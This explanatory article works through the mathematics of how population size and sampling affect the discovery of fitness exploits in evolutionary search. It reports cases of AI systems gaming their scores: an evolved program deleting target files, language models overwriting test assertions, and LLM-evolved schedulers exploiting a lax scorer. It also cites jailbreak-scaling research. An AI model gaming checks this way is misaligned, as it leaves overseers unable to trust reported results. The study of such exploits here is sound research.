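# Population size and the chance of finding rare fitness exploits in evolutionary search

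## What a fitness exploit is and how a population search can find one

In evolutionary search, a computer keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one, and breeds new ones from those that score best. Researchers have used it to evolve simulated walking creatures, optical lenses and repairs for faulty software. Sometimes a candidate scores well without doing the job. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which programs scored higher the closer their output came to a target that the experimenters had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs had perfect scores but were plainly broken. One of them had deleted the target files, and because the scoring code then had nothing to compare output against, it gave every program full marks.

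Such a candidate is a fitness exploit. A bigger population holds more candidates and will sometimes turn up more exploits. Whether it does depends on what makes the exploit rare, what else changes when the population grows, and what happens to an exploit once the search has produced it.

### How a genetic algorithm works

The genetic algorithm is the standard form of evolutionary search. *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) uses a compact one to repair faulty programs. The steps below follow that algorithm because Lehman and colleagues cite the paper as their source for the deleted files, although the paper itself does not mention the deletion.

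1. The designer chooses an encoding, a format in which a computer can store and alter any candidate. Many genetic algorithms use a string of zeros and ones. Schulte and colleagues used a list of assembly instructions, the low-level commands into which a compiler translates a program.
2. The algorithm fills a starting population with N candidates, where N is the population size. Theoretical models usually draw them at random, with a coin flip for each bit. Schulte and colleagues worked from the faulty program and kept 40 variants of it.
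3. A fitness function gives each candidate a score. For a repair, the score was a weighted count of the tests that the program passed. A program that failed to assemble got zero.
4. Selection picks parents, with a bias towards high scores. In a tournament of size three, which Schulte and colleagues used, the algorithm draws three candidates and takes the best of them.
5. Crossover and mutation turn parents into new candidates. Crossover cuts two parents and exchanges everything after the cut. Mutation makes a small random change: here it copied an instruction to another place, deleted one, or swapped two. Mutation produced 90% of the new variants and crossover the rest.
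6. The new candidates form the next generation, in some algorithms together with the best of the old one, and the loop returns to scoring. The repair runs ended when a variant passed every test, or after ten generations.

Such a run scores at most about 400 candidates, 40 in each of ten generations. This total is the evaluation budget, E. Schulte and colleagues note that populations and generation counts in the hundreds or thousands are more typical, but their small budget was often enough to find a repair, since some repairs took a single swap of two instructions. Their mutation and crossover steps had no safety checks and could easily produce a variant that deletes files, so they scored the variants inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that protects the real one.

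### Exploits, intended solutions and the score

A fitness exploit is a candidate that scores highly on the fitness function but fails the purpose that the designer wanted the function to measure. An intended solution scores highly because it serves that purpose. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a paper on language models that learn from rewards, distinguishes the two by closing the loophole in the scoring and scoring the same response again. If the response earned the reward only while the loophole was open, it was a hack. For the deleted files, this would mean restoring and write-protecting them, then rerunning the "perfect" programs.

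The test needs a person who already knows where the loophole is, but selection uses only the score. *SimHack* (2026) describes a present-day version of this situation. A language model in training is given 992 programming problems, on which it can earn a high reward either by writing a correct algorithm or by overwriting the assertions, the lines of test code that check the answer. The reward does not show which method the model used.

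This matters for the theory of population size, which takes "best" to mean "highest-scoring". Lobo (2011) reviews that theory in *Idealized Dynamic Population Sizing for Uniformly Scaled Problems*. The theory's models assume that a problem splits into separate parts of k bits each, so each part has 2^k possible settings. In each part, one setting, called a building block, is superior to the rest and belongs to the global optimum, the candidate with the highest score. The term is also used more loosely for a short group of settings that raises fitness and that crossover can combine with others.

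The definition does not depend on what the designer wanted. The building blocks are pieces of whichever solution scores highest, whether that is an exploit or the intended solution, so a result about the population needed to assemble them applies to either. When the score has a maximum, such as the number of tests passed, the two tend to tie, and the outcome then depends largely on which one the search reaches first. An exploit can outscore every candidate that does the task as intended if the score has no maximum, as with speed or height.

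A search's proposal distribution gives the probability of generating each possible candidate, whether by random initialisation, mutation, crossover or a language model that writes programs. The sampling probability, p, is the chance that a new candidate is the exploit. Both depend heavily on the encoding. Schulte and colleagues allowed only instructions that the faulty program already contained, so an exploit that needed any other instruction had a sampling probability of zero, and no population size would have produced it.

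A peak's basin of attraction is the set of candidates from which small improvements lead to that peak. A search that has a candidate in the basin can climb to the peak without having to draw it directly.

### Three meanings of "rare"

People call an exploit rare when random sampling seldom finds it, when its basin of attraction is small, or when mutation easily destroys it. An exploit can have one of these properties without the others.

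If a score counts the ones in a string of 100 bits, the top candidate is the string of all ones. It is one string among about 10^30, so a random starting population of any practical size will almost certainly not contain it. The search still reaches it, because changing any zero to a one raises the score, which puts every other string in its basin. Search can easily find an exploit with a basin like this, even though random sampling would almost never produce it.

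*A Large Population Size Can Be Unhelpful in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2012) describes a problem with the opposite character. The all-ones string again has the highest score, but its basin contains only strings that open with a long unbroken run of ones. For strings of n bits, the run must have length ln²n + 2. For 100 bits that is about 23, and roughly one random string in eight million qualifies. A string with a shorter run scores worse than any string that opens with two zeros, so selection pulls the population towards the all-zeros string, a lower peak.

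An exploit is fragile if mutation often breaks its copies. In the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, mutation flips each of the n bits with probability 1/n. If an exploit depends on ten exact bits in a string of 100, about 90% of its mutated copies keep all ten. If it depends on all 100 bits, only about 37% do. Whether the exploit survives also depends on the selection rule. Chen and colleagues keep the best N from parents and offspring together, so a high-scoring exploit stays in the population even when all its offspring are broken. An algorithm that discards the parents each generation would lose it in that case.

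Fragility can also affect which candidates spread. Lehman and colleagues describe evolved programs that grew over the generations by accumulating code that did nothing. This code didn't raise a program's score, but it made a random change less likely to hit a part that mattered, so padded programs left more undamaged offspring. By the same logic, a sturdy candidate with a middling score can outbreed a fragile exploit with a better one.

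Increasing the population size most directly affects the chance of finding exploits that are unlikely to be sampled. If an exploit has a small basin of attraction, success depends largely on how fast selection pulls the population elsewhere. If it is fragile, success depends largely on how many intact copies each generation leaves.

### Two meanings of "a larger population"

Suppose a search runs 100 candidates for 50 generations, for a total of 5,000 evaluations. Doubling the population to 200 raises the total to 10,000 if the search still runs for 50 generations, but keeps it at 5,000 if the search runs for only 25.

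If the number of generations is fixed, doubling the population gives the search twice as many chances to produce an exploit, which should help at least somewhat. A report that a larger population found more loopholes may therefore only reflect a bigger search. If the budget is fixed, a larger population runs for fewer generations, leaving less time for selection to spread a promising candidate and for mutation to improve it. The larger population is then worth using if the exploit is more likely to come from sampling many candidates per generation than from improving candidates over many generations.

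Researchers who use language models to write the candidates must similarly choose how to divide a budget. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) treats a budget as the number of independent runs multiplied by the number of iterations in each, and compares ways of dividing it over a grid of forty runs by 200 iterations. The best division varied with the search strategy, the task and the size of the budget, and the best number of iterations was often well below the number commonly used. Forty runs are not equivalent to a population of forty, because candidates in separate runs never compete or interbreed, but the problem of how to divide a budget applies to both.

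Two searches that produce the same number of candidates may use different amounts of compute. In a companion paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, the same researchers (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured compute in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A candidate the model produced by editing earlier programs took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while one it wrote from the task description alone took about 4,000 to 6,000. In a classical genetic algorithm, the two would usually take about the same amount of compute, so the older theory can count evaluations alone.

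### From a single candidate to a discovery

An exploit may be in the starting population, or crossover or mutation may produce it later. The sizing models that Lobo reviews leave out the later route because they assume no mutation and treat the starting population as the only source of building blocks.

The exploit must then survive selection, which a top score does not guarantee. If a population of 40 fills the next generation through 40 tournaments of three, the single best candidate has about one chance in twenty of never entering a tournament and so leaving no offspring. Raising the population to 4,000 hardly changes that chance, because the number of tournaments grows along with the number of candidates. But a larger population can contain several copies of the exploit, or of its pieces, so losing one matters less.

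An exploit that survives can spread quickly. Oved and colleagues found this on a task of scheduling 300 database transactions. The scoring code accepted a program that scheduled only three of them and gave it five times the baseline score. In the worst affected run, the 69 top-ranked programs were all the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates scored at its level.

Some searches can find an exploit without the whole chain. If the experimenter keeps the best candidate ever scored, one appearance is enough, and survival and spread affect only how many copies there are to look at. An experimenter who keeps only the final population will miss an exploit that appeared in the third generation and died out in the fourth. Deleting the target files is a different kind of exception because it changed the scoring for everyone, so the program responsible gained no advantage over its neighbours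 and needed no descendants.

### What people expect a larger population to do

One expectation is that larger populations find more loopholes, because each additional candidate is another chance to hit a flaw in the scoring. An experimenter who keeps only the top result will then keep the candidate that exploits the flaw. Oved and colleagues write that "taking the maximum over many runs is how you find the exploits". Chen and colleagues report that practitioners commonly believe large populations help because they are more diverse. That diversity presumably includes candidates that no designer thought to rule out.

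Sizing theory suggests that a larger population mainly finds better intended solutions, provided those solutions outscore the exploit. Selection compares whole candidates, so a good building block can lose because the rest of its candidate is poor. A larger population holds more copies of the block and can tolerate more of these mistakes. On this account, a small population ends up with the exploit because it has lost the building blocks of something better. But a larger population doesn't always reach a higher score. On the problem with the tiny basin, Chen and colleagues proved that a large enough population almost never reaches the top candidate in a reasonable number of generations, while a small one has a modest chance.

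Others would say that population size hardly matters, because most exploits are common enough for a small population to find. Lehman and colleagues observe that a loophole is often "functionally simpler" than the real goal. One of their contributors expected a long search for a controller to brake landing aircraft, but got suspiciously perfect scores almost immediately because of a numerical overflow in the simulator. The scheduling exploit was also found early and with little computation.

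These cases show that common exploits exist. They are weak evidence about how many rare ones there are, because nobody can report a loophole that no search has found, and Lehman and colleagues selected their 32 stories from 90 submissions. This gap in the evidence matters because population size affects the chance of finding common and rare exploits very differently. If one random candidate in ten is an exploit, a starting population of 40 will almost certainly contain one, and increasing it to 4,000 barely raises the chance. If one in 100,000 is an exploit, the same increase raises the chance from about 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 25.

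## The chance that the starting population contains the exploit

A starting population misses an exploit only if every candidate in it does. One random candidate misses with probability 1 − p, where p is the sampling probability. If the N candidates are independent draws, they all miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one copy is

1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, 1 − p is almost equal to e^(−p), so the chance is about 1 − e^(−Np). The product Np is the expected number of copies. At Np = 1 the chance is 63% rather than 100%, because some populations get two or three copies and others get none.

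Solving for N gives the population needed for a chosen failure probability δ, the chance of missing the exploit that the experimenter will accept:

N ≈ ln(1/δ)/p

If one random candidate in 1,000 is the exploit, a starting population of 3,000 has a 5% chance of missing it, 4,600 a 1% chance and 6,900 a 0.1% chance. The number of candidates needed depends far more on how rare the exploit is than on how small the chance of missing it must be. Cutting that chance fiftyfold, from 5% to 0.1%, takes 2.3 times as many candidates, while an exploit fifty times as rare takes fifty times as many to keep the same chance.

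### Counting rarity in bits

Suppose an exploit needs k particular bits in particular positions of a binary string, and the other bits make no difference. If a coin flip sets each bit, p is 1/2^k. Lobo notes that the expected supply in the starting population is N/2^k. This doesn't depend on the length of the whole string, so a ten-bit exploit is as common among strings of 10,000 bits as among strings of 20. Each further bit doubles the population needed for the same expected supply. Pelikan, Goldberg and Cantú-Paz (2000), in *Bayesian Optimization Algorithm, Population Sizing, and Time to Convergence*, conclude that the population must grow at least exponentially with the size of the building block.

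The table applies the formula to an exploit of ten bits (p = 1/1,024) and one of twenty (p = 1/1,048,576).

| Population size | Expected copies, 10 bits | Chance of at least one, 10 bits | Expected copies, 20 bits | Chance of at least one, 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 62% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 977 | almost 100% | 0.95 | 61% |

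When Np is far below 1, the starting population is very unlikely to contain the exploit. The chance is roughly Np, so doubling the population only raises a 0.1% chance to 0.2%. When Np is between about 0.1 and 3, the chance is sensitive to N and ranges from 10% to 95%. Above about 5, the exploit is almost certainly present, so more candidates mostly add extra copies, which may help it survive selection.

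Even in the sensitive regime, doubling the starting population raises the chance that it contains the exploit by at most 25 percentage points, from 50% to 75%. A tenfold increase raises the chance by at most about 70 points, from 23% to 92%.

With 1,000 candidates, the sensitive regime covers exploits of about 9 to 13 bits, and with a million it covers about 19 to 23 bits. A modest change in population size therefore matters only for exploits in a fairly narrow band of rarity, and a designer who has not found the exploit cannot know whether it lies in that band. But increasing the population from 1,000 to a million raises the chance that it contains a 15-bit exploit from 3% to near certainty.

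### Counting every pattern

John Holland, who introduced genetic algorithms, approached the question of supply by counting all the patterns in a population. He called these patterns schemata. A schema fixes the bits at some positions and leaves the rest free, so one string matches many schemata at once. In 1975, Holland estimated that a random population of N strings contains on the order of N³ schemata, and he called this implicit parallelism. According to *Designing Efficient and Accurate Parallel Genetic Algorithms* (Cantú-Paz, 1999), it became one of the common arguments for why genetic algorithms work well.

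Cantú-Paz also sets out David Goldberg's later derivation of the estimate. Goldberg counted the schemata in one string whose fixed positions all fit within a window of L adjacent bits, then multiplied that count by the population size. Large populations contain many duplicates of the schemata with few fixed bits. Goldberg therefore set the population size to N = 2^(L/2) and kept only the half of the schemata with more than L/2 fixed bits. For strings of length ℓ, this leaves at least (ℓ − L + 1)N³/4 schemata.

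With 100-bit strings and a population of 1,024, the window is 20 bits wide and the bound comes to about 22 billion schemata, but the chance that this population contains one particular setting of 20 adjacent bits is only 0.1%. The count is large because each string matches millions of schemata, which does not make any particular long schema more likely to be present. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) gives a version of the derivation that sets the population to c·2^k, where k is the number of fixed positions and c is the expected number of copies of any given schema. The cubic growth therefore comes from counting schemata short enough for the population to hold, and an exploit may need more bits than that.

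Goldberg, Kumara Sastry and Thomas Latoza asked in 2001 for a guarantee instead of a count. They divided the string into m parts of k positions each and asked what population would contain every possible setting of a part. A designer does not know in advance which setting is best, so it makes sense to demand all of them. Liao (2019), in *Population Sizing for Selecto-Recombinative Genetic Algorithms Using Optimal Mixing*, restates their equation. Let χ be the number of values a position can take, which is 2 for bits. A part has χ^k settings, and each is absent with probability about e^(−N/χ^k). The expected number of absent settings is therefore χ^k·e^(−N/χ^k), and the chance that none is absent is about e raised to minus that number. Setting this chance equal to 1 − 1/m and solving gives a population of about

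N ≈ χ^k (k ln χ + ln m)

The k ln χ term accounts for the extra candidates needed when we don't know which setting matters. With ten parts of ten bits each, the equation gives about 9,400 candidates. Supplying one known ten-bit setting with the same 10% risk of failure takes about 2,360.

A population that meets this requirement contains every setting of each part, including any that opens a loophole the designer wants to avoid. The guarantee excludes only exploits whose bits span two parts. Designers who follow sizing theory often use even larger populations. Goldberg (2002), in *Ensuring Building Block Supply*, remarks that the population needed for supply is often smaller than the one needed for selection to choose correctly between building blocks. When that is so, a starting population large enough for good decisions will almost certainly contain any exploit as short as its building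 blocks.

In experiments, researchers often find the required population size by trial and error. *Improving genetic algorithms performance via deterministic population shrinkage* (2024) doubles the starting population until it reaches 98% reliability, then runs a binary search between the largest size that fell short and the smallest that passed. Finally, it removes a random 1% of the candidates at a time for as long as the population stays reliable.

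The same approach can estimate how rare a known exploit is. If 12 of 100 fresh populations of 1,000 contain it, then 88 lack it, so e^(−1000p) is about 0.88 and p is about 1 in 7,800. The experimenter needs a way to recognise the exploit, but does not need to know how many bits it takes.

### Supply when the candidates are programs

In genetic programming, each candidate is a program, usually represented as a tree. The inner nodes hold functions such as addition, and the leaves hold terminals, which are inputs or constants. A building block is a small fragment of such a tree. It has no fixed position, so it can occur in several places in the same tree.

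Sastry, O'Reilly and Goldberg (2004), in *Population Sizing for Genetic Programming Based Upon Decision Making*, restate a supply equation that they had derived with a fourth colleague, Hill, the year before:

N = (1/λ) · 2^k · κ · (ln κ − ln ε)

- N is the population size.
- λ is the average number of nodes in a tree.
- k is the number of nodes in the fragment, functions and terminals together.
- κ is the number of different fragments of that shape. With f functions and t terminals to choose from, a fragment made of one function and two terminals has κ = f·t².
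- ε is the supply error, the acceptable chance that some fragment of that shape is missing.

The at-least-one formula leads to the same result. A full binary tree of λ nodes has about λ/2^k places where a fragment of k nodes fits. Each of the κ possible fragments occupies a given place with probability 1/κ, so N trees hold about C = Nλ/(2^k·κ) copies of it. A given fragment is missing with probability e^(−C), and the chance that at least one of the κ fragments is missing is at most about κ·e^(−C). Setting that bound equal to ε and solving for N gives the equation. Here κ counts the alternatives, as 2^k does for bit strings, while 2^k reflects how few places in a tree fit the fragment.

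Larger trees reduce the population needed because each has more places where a fragment can occur, and so counts as more draws. With four functions and four terminals, a fragment of one function with two terminals below it has k = 3 and κ = 64. For a 5% supply error, the equation gives a population of about 115 trees if each has 32 nodes, and about 57 if each has 64.

An exploit made of one particular fragment needs fewer trees, since the other 63 fragments can be missing. Ten trees of 32 nodes offer about 40 places for the fragment and have a 46% chance of containing it. Larger fragments are much rarer. A fragment of three functions and four terminals has 16,384 versions, and if the same approximation holds, 1,000 trees have about a 1.5% chance of containing a given version. Sastry and colleagues report that genetic programming populations range from ten to a million or more, which spans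 all three regimes for an exploit of this kind, and that there is no practical guide for choosing a size.

The equation assumes that every fragment in a tree affects what the program does. Sastry and colleagues warn that it underestimates the population needed when trees carry idle code, known as bloat. For example, an instruction that would delete the target files does nothing in a branch that never runs. If only a quarter of the places in a tree affected its behaviour, the population would have to grow from 115 trees to about 460.

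### Starting populations that are not uniform

Standard initialisation makes every candidate equally likely and draws each one independently. Small departures from this can change p substantially. Suppose the exploit is a run of ten ones. If the initialisation sets each bit to one with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, p rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 165. If the probability is 0.4, p falls to about 1 in 9,500. The population needed is therefore about 58 times larger at 0.4 than at 0.6, and a designer who chose the probability for an unrelated reason might never notice the effect.

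The instructions available to a program can matter just as much. In *Boolean Functions Fitness Spaces*, Langdon and Poli (1998) studied programs that compute functions of true-or-false inputs, partly by listing them all and partly by random sampling. One task, parity, was to determine whether the number of true inputs is even or odd. They found that including XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, dramatically changed the distribution of scores, because two XORs compute the parity of three inputs, while AND, OR and NOT need a much larger expression. An exploit could likewise be rare in one instruction set and common in another, even if the loophole in the scoring is the same.

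When candidates consist of real numbers, such as the lengths and stiffnesses of a simulated creature's limbs, the chance of sampling any exact value is zero, so the useful quantity is the share of the search space that the exploit occupies. If the exploit works whenever three parameters all lie in the top 5% of their ranges, each uniformly sampled candidate contains it with probability p = 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. *Building-Block Supply in Real-Coded Genetic Algorithms*, by Ahn and Ramakrishna, extends the supply models to real-valued candidates.

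Some searches do not start from random candidates. The program-repair search that produced variants of a single faulty program gave a high probability to variants one edit away and almost none to variants ten edits away. A language model also proposes some candidates more often than others, and p can be found only by measuring it.

Candidates are not independent when some are copies of others. If 1,000 candidates consist of 100 different strings with ten copies of each, the chance of containing the ten-bit exploit is 9%, compared with 62% for 1,000 independent candidates. Deliberately avoiding repeats helps only if the designer knows which ten bits the exploit depends on, and designers rarely do. A population of 1,024 that covers every setting of those bits is certain to contain the exploit, while 1,024 random draws would have a 63% chance.

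### Many ways to write the same loophole

The assumption of one exact pattern is probably the least realistic, because a loophole usually depends on what a candidate does, and many different candidates can do the same thing. If M different settings of k bits all trigger the exploit, p is M/2^k, so doubling M has the same effect as shortening the pattern by one bit. A 20-bit exploit with 64 equivalent settings has p = 1/16,384 and a 6% chance of appearing among 1,000 candidates, compared with 0.1% for a single setting. With 1,024 equivalent settings, p is 1/1,024, the same as for an exact ten-bit pattern, and the chance is 62%.

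Freedom of position has a similar effect. Suppose that a ten-bit pattern works anywhere in a 100-bit string, as a harmful instruction might work on any line of a program. It has 91 possible positions, and for most patterns p is about 8.5%. A population of 40 then contains it with a chance of 97%. If the pattern worked in only one position, the chance would be under 4%. (Separate loopholes in the same scorer, each with its own p, are a different matter, because they affect how many exploits a search finds.)

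If crossover can assemble an exploit from pieces, the starting population needs to contain only the pieces. *Investigation of the Exponential Population Scheme for Genetic Algorithms* (Lin and Yu, 2018) gives the chance that a population of N candidates contains all m pieces of k bits as (1 − (1 − 2^−k)^N)^m. For a 20-bit exploit in four five-bit pieces, about 115 candidates give a 90% chance that every piece is present. A 90% chance that one candidate contains the whole 20-bit pattern requires about 2.4 million. The smaller population helps only if selection keeps the pieces until crossover combines them, and the pieces of some exploits add nothing to fitness until the exploit is complete.

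Lin and Yu also point out that, with population size on a logarithmic scale, the curve approaches a step as m grows. By their formula, the chance that the population contains a single five-bit piece rises from 10% to 90% as the population grows from about 3 to about 73. The chance that it contains all of a hundred such pieces rises by the same amount between about 119 and 216. The limit of 25 percentage points per doubling therefore does not apply to an exploit with many parts.

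The smallest possible piece is a single bit. For each string length tested, Liao ran a million trials to find how many random strings it takes before both 0 and 1 occur at every position. The average was close to 0.985·log₂ℓ + 2.5 for strings of length ℓ, or about nine strings at 100 bits. Among nine random candidates, every position would therefore usually have a 1 in at least one candidate, but the string of 100 ones would almost certainly be missing.

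There is evidence that many different programs produce the same behaviour. Langdon reports in a tutorial that, above some threshold size, the proportion of programs that compute each function no longer depends on their length. The evidence for tree-shaped programs is experimental, but there is a proof for linear ones such as machine code. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with length, but the number that behave in a given way grows at the same rate. So an exploit that consists of a behaviour does not become half as likely with every bit added to the program, as the count for exact patterns might suggest.

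Lehman and colleagues remark that loopholes are often functionally simpler than the real goal. If simple behaviours have more encodings than complicated ones, which seems likely, then random sampling is more likely to produce a loophole of that kind than the intended solution. A starting population too small to contain a working solution could therefore already contain the exploit.

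## How the number of loopholes found grows with sampling

Doubling the starting population N matters for a single exploit only if the probability of sampling that exploit is in a narrow band around 1/N. But a scorer may have many loopholes, some common and some extremely rare. At any population size, a few of them may then have probabilities in that band, so each increase in sampling uncovers some more.

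Suppose loophole i has sampling probability p_i. As for a single exploit, N independent draws find it with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^N. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of different loopholes found:

S(N) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^N]

The sum holds even if one candidate can use two loopholes at once, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. The sum grows at a rate that depends on how much the p_i vary.

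### Loopholes of very different rarity

If the probabilities of 60 loopholes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^−8 to 10^−2, each factor of ten contains ten loopholes. A sample of 10,000 draws finds most loopholes more common than about 1 in 10,000 and misses most of the rarer ones. Taking ten times as many draws lowers that boundary to about 1 in 100,000 and finds about ten more loopholes.

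The table compares this with 60 loopholes that all have p = 10^−5, the midpoint of the same scale.

| Draws | Expected number found, even log spread | Expected number found, all p = 10^−5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 22.5 | 5.7 |
| 100,000 | 32.5 | 37.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 42.5 | 60.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 52.1 | 60.0 |

If all the loopholes are equally likely to be drawn, there will probably be none in the first thousand draws, and almost all of them will appear between 10,000 and a million draws. Several loopholes appear even in a small sample if their probabilities vary widely, but about eight are still undiscovered after ten million draws.

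With the even spread, doubling the sample adds about three loopholes in the middle of the range. The chance of finding at least one new loophole is therefore about 95%, although the chance of finding any particular loophole rises by at most 25 percentage points. If there were only one loophole per factor of ten, doubling the sample would add 0.3 on average.

The growth curve depends on how loopholes are distributed across probabilities. If each tenfold range of probability contains twice as many loopholes as the next more common range, each tenfold increase in sampling finds about twice as many new loopholes as the previous increase. If each range contains half as many, each increase finds about half as many.

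### Estimating what is still unseen

A designer doesn't know the p_i, but can use the loopholes found only once to learn about those not yet found. Alan Turing developed an estimate based on this idea while breaking Enigma codes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next draw reveals a new loophole is f₁/N, where f₁ is the number of loopholes that have appeared exactly once in N draws. To see why, note that a loophole with probability p_i per draw appears exactly once with probability N·p_i·(1 − p_i)^(N−1). Dividing by N gives p_i·(1 − p_i)^(N−1), the chance that the first N − 1 draws miss the loophole and the Nth hits it. Summed over all loopholes, this is the chance that the Nth draw reveals a new one, which is almost the same as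 the chance for the next draw when N is large.

In the log-scale example, an average of about 4.3 loopholes appear exactly once, whether the sample is 1,000 or 100,000 draws. Dividing 4.3 by the number of draws gives an estimate of about 1 in 2,300 per draw after 10,000 draws and about 1 in 23,000 after 100,000.

Estimating how many loopholes remain is much harder. A common method, Chao1, adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of loopholes that have appeared exactly once and exactly twice. After 10,000 draws in the example, f₂ averages about 2.2, so Chao1 gives a total of about 27 when the true total is 60. Böhme describes Chao1 as a lower bound, and it falls well below the true total when the unseen loopholes differ widely in rarity.

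A better formula cannot fully solve this problem. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* considers a program with two groups containing similar numbers of bugs, where the bugs in one group are found far more rarely. Early on, the curve of bugs found looks the same as it would without the rare group, so any extrapolation gives about half the true total. Short-range forecasts are more reliable, and Böhme mentions a rule of thumb from ecology that limits them to twice the current sample size.

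If no loophole has appeared, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, even when the sample is too small to be reassuring. The rule of three is more useful here because it gives an upper bound. If p is the chance that one draw uses any loophole, E independent draws contain none with probability (1 − p)^E. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/E, so if E draws contain no loophole, p is below about 3/E at 95% confidence. After 5,000 draws without a loophole, that bound is about 1 in 1,700.

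Finding no exploit in 5,000 draws is a weak guarantee. If p, the chance that a draw contains an exploit, were at the upper bound, another 5,000 draws would have a 95% chance of finding one. Showing that p is below one in a million takes about three million draws without an exploit, and someone has to be able to recognise an exploit in any of them.

Böhme bounds the chance of an error another way when none has appeared. He counts kinds of behaviour, such as the paths that inputs take through a program. Any input that exposes an error would show a behaviour not yet seen, so f₁/N, where f₁ is now the number of behaviours seen exactly once, estimates an upper limit on the chance of an error. If 50 of 5,000 candidates each behave in a way that no other does, the limit is 1%. The rule of three gives 0.06% for the same sample, and is tighter whenever more than three behaviours have appeared exactly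 once.

### Evidence from fuzzing

Fuzzing provides the closest large-scale measurement of how discoveries grow with sampling. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They ran LibFuzzer for six hours at a time, four times on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's platform for testing open-source software, and twenty times on each of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities. They ran AFL ten times on each of six other programs, for at least 96 hours.

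Böhme and Falk report their results in numbers of machines, but they simulated the extra machines by dividing every time stamp in their recorded runs by the number of machines they wanted to represent. Six hours on one machine became 45 minutes on eight. A "machine" in their results is therefore a measure of how many inputs the fuzzer tries, and the method assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly and without overhead.

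In the fuzzing experiments, each doubling of the number of inputs added a roughly constant number of discoveries, as in the log-scale example. A straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explained 98.8% of the variation in the number of OSS-Fuzz runs that crashed. For the known vulnerabilities, it explained 98.6% in one-minute campaigns and 97.3% in eight-minute ones. The number of inputs that AFL kept for reaching new code also followed a straight line for three of the six AFL programs, and grew more slowly than that for the other three.

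The fit for OSS-Fuzz is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data cover only one to eight machines. Over that range, a straight line would also explain about 99% of the variation in discoveries that grew as N^0.3. The one-minute vulnerability data are a better test because they extend to 256 machines, and over that range a straight line would explain only about 95% of the variation under the same power law. But they cover just 25 programs. Most of the other results concern code coverage, the amount of a program that the inputs reach. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) cautions that the fuzzer with the best coverage may not be the best at finding bugs.

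Böhme and Falk explain the pattern with the same sum of 1 − (1 − p_i)^N terms. They ran a simulation with probabilities drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the chance of discovering a single bug followed an S-shaped curve. With a thousand bugs, these curves added up to a nearly straight line. They point out that the result fails if there is only one bug or if all bugs are equally likely to be found, so the pattern is an observation about how these probabilities are distributed in real programs. A scorer with two or three loopholes may not follow it.

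Later evidence is less direct. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment by Liyanage and colleagues in which code coverage grew roughly logarithmically. Cantina's *ai vs human security audit benchmark* reports that 24% of long security audits by AI systems reached a clear ceiling, while 74% were still producing new findings when their budget ran out. These are a vendor's own figures, but they suggest that audits often stop well before finding everything they could.

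The spread of probabilities also depends on how the inputs are generated. Microsoft notes that after a sophisticated fuzzer has run for millions of iterations and stopped finding bugs, a new five-line Python fuzzer can find many more. It concludes that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. The encoding and the mutation operator have a similar influence in evolutionary search.

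### Power laws in repeated sampling from language models

A related pattern appears when language models make many attempts at each of a set of tasks, and a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. Brown and colleagues measured this on mathematical problems, and Hughes and colleagues on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to produce something it has been trained to refuse. In both studies, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts per task. Once most tasks are solved, that quantity nearly equals the share still unsolved.

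This is odd, because the chance of failing a single task on all k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. If a task has a 10% chance of remaining unsolved after k attempts, it has a 1% chance after 2k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed the two studies' data on 128 mathematical problems and 159 harmful prompts. The failure rate on individual tasks did fall exponentially, and the power law came from averaging over tasks of very different difficulty.

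Suppose that, near p = 0, the density of tasks with success probability p is C·p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. For large k, the average failure rate is then

∫ (1 − p)^k · C·p^(b−1) dp ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant for any given b. At any value of k, the tasks still unsolved are mostly those with p around 1/k or less, so the share unsolved depends on how many tasks are that hard. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse. Under mild conditions, a power law in k can arise only if the density has this form near zero.

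If b = 0.3, for example, each tenfold range of p contains half as many tasks as the next easier range, and ten times as many attempts halve the share unsolved. Cutting that share to a tenth takes about 2,000 times as many attempts. If b is close to zero, the tasks are spread almost evenly on a log scale, as in the example of the 60 loopholes. An even spread must stop at some lowest value of p, and Schaeffer and colleagues show that the failure rate then falls exponentially once k is large enough to reach the hardest tasks.

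Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned was the one model in the jailbreaking data that did not follow a power law. Every prompt jailbroke it within the number of attempts allowed, so it had no tail of very hard prompts to slow the rise in the average success rate. A scorer whose loopholes are all fairly easy to find would also depart from a power law.

### Forecasting behaviour that has not yet appeared

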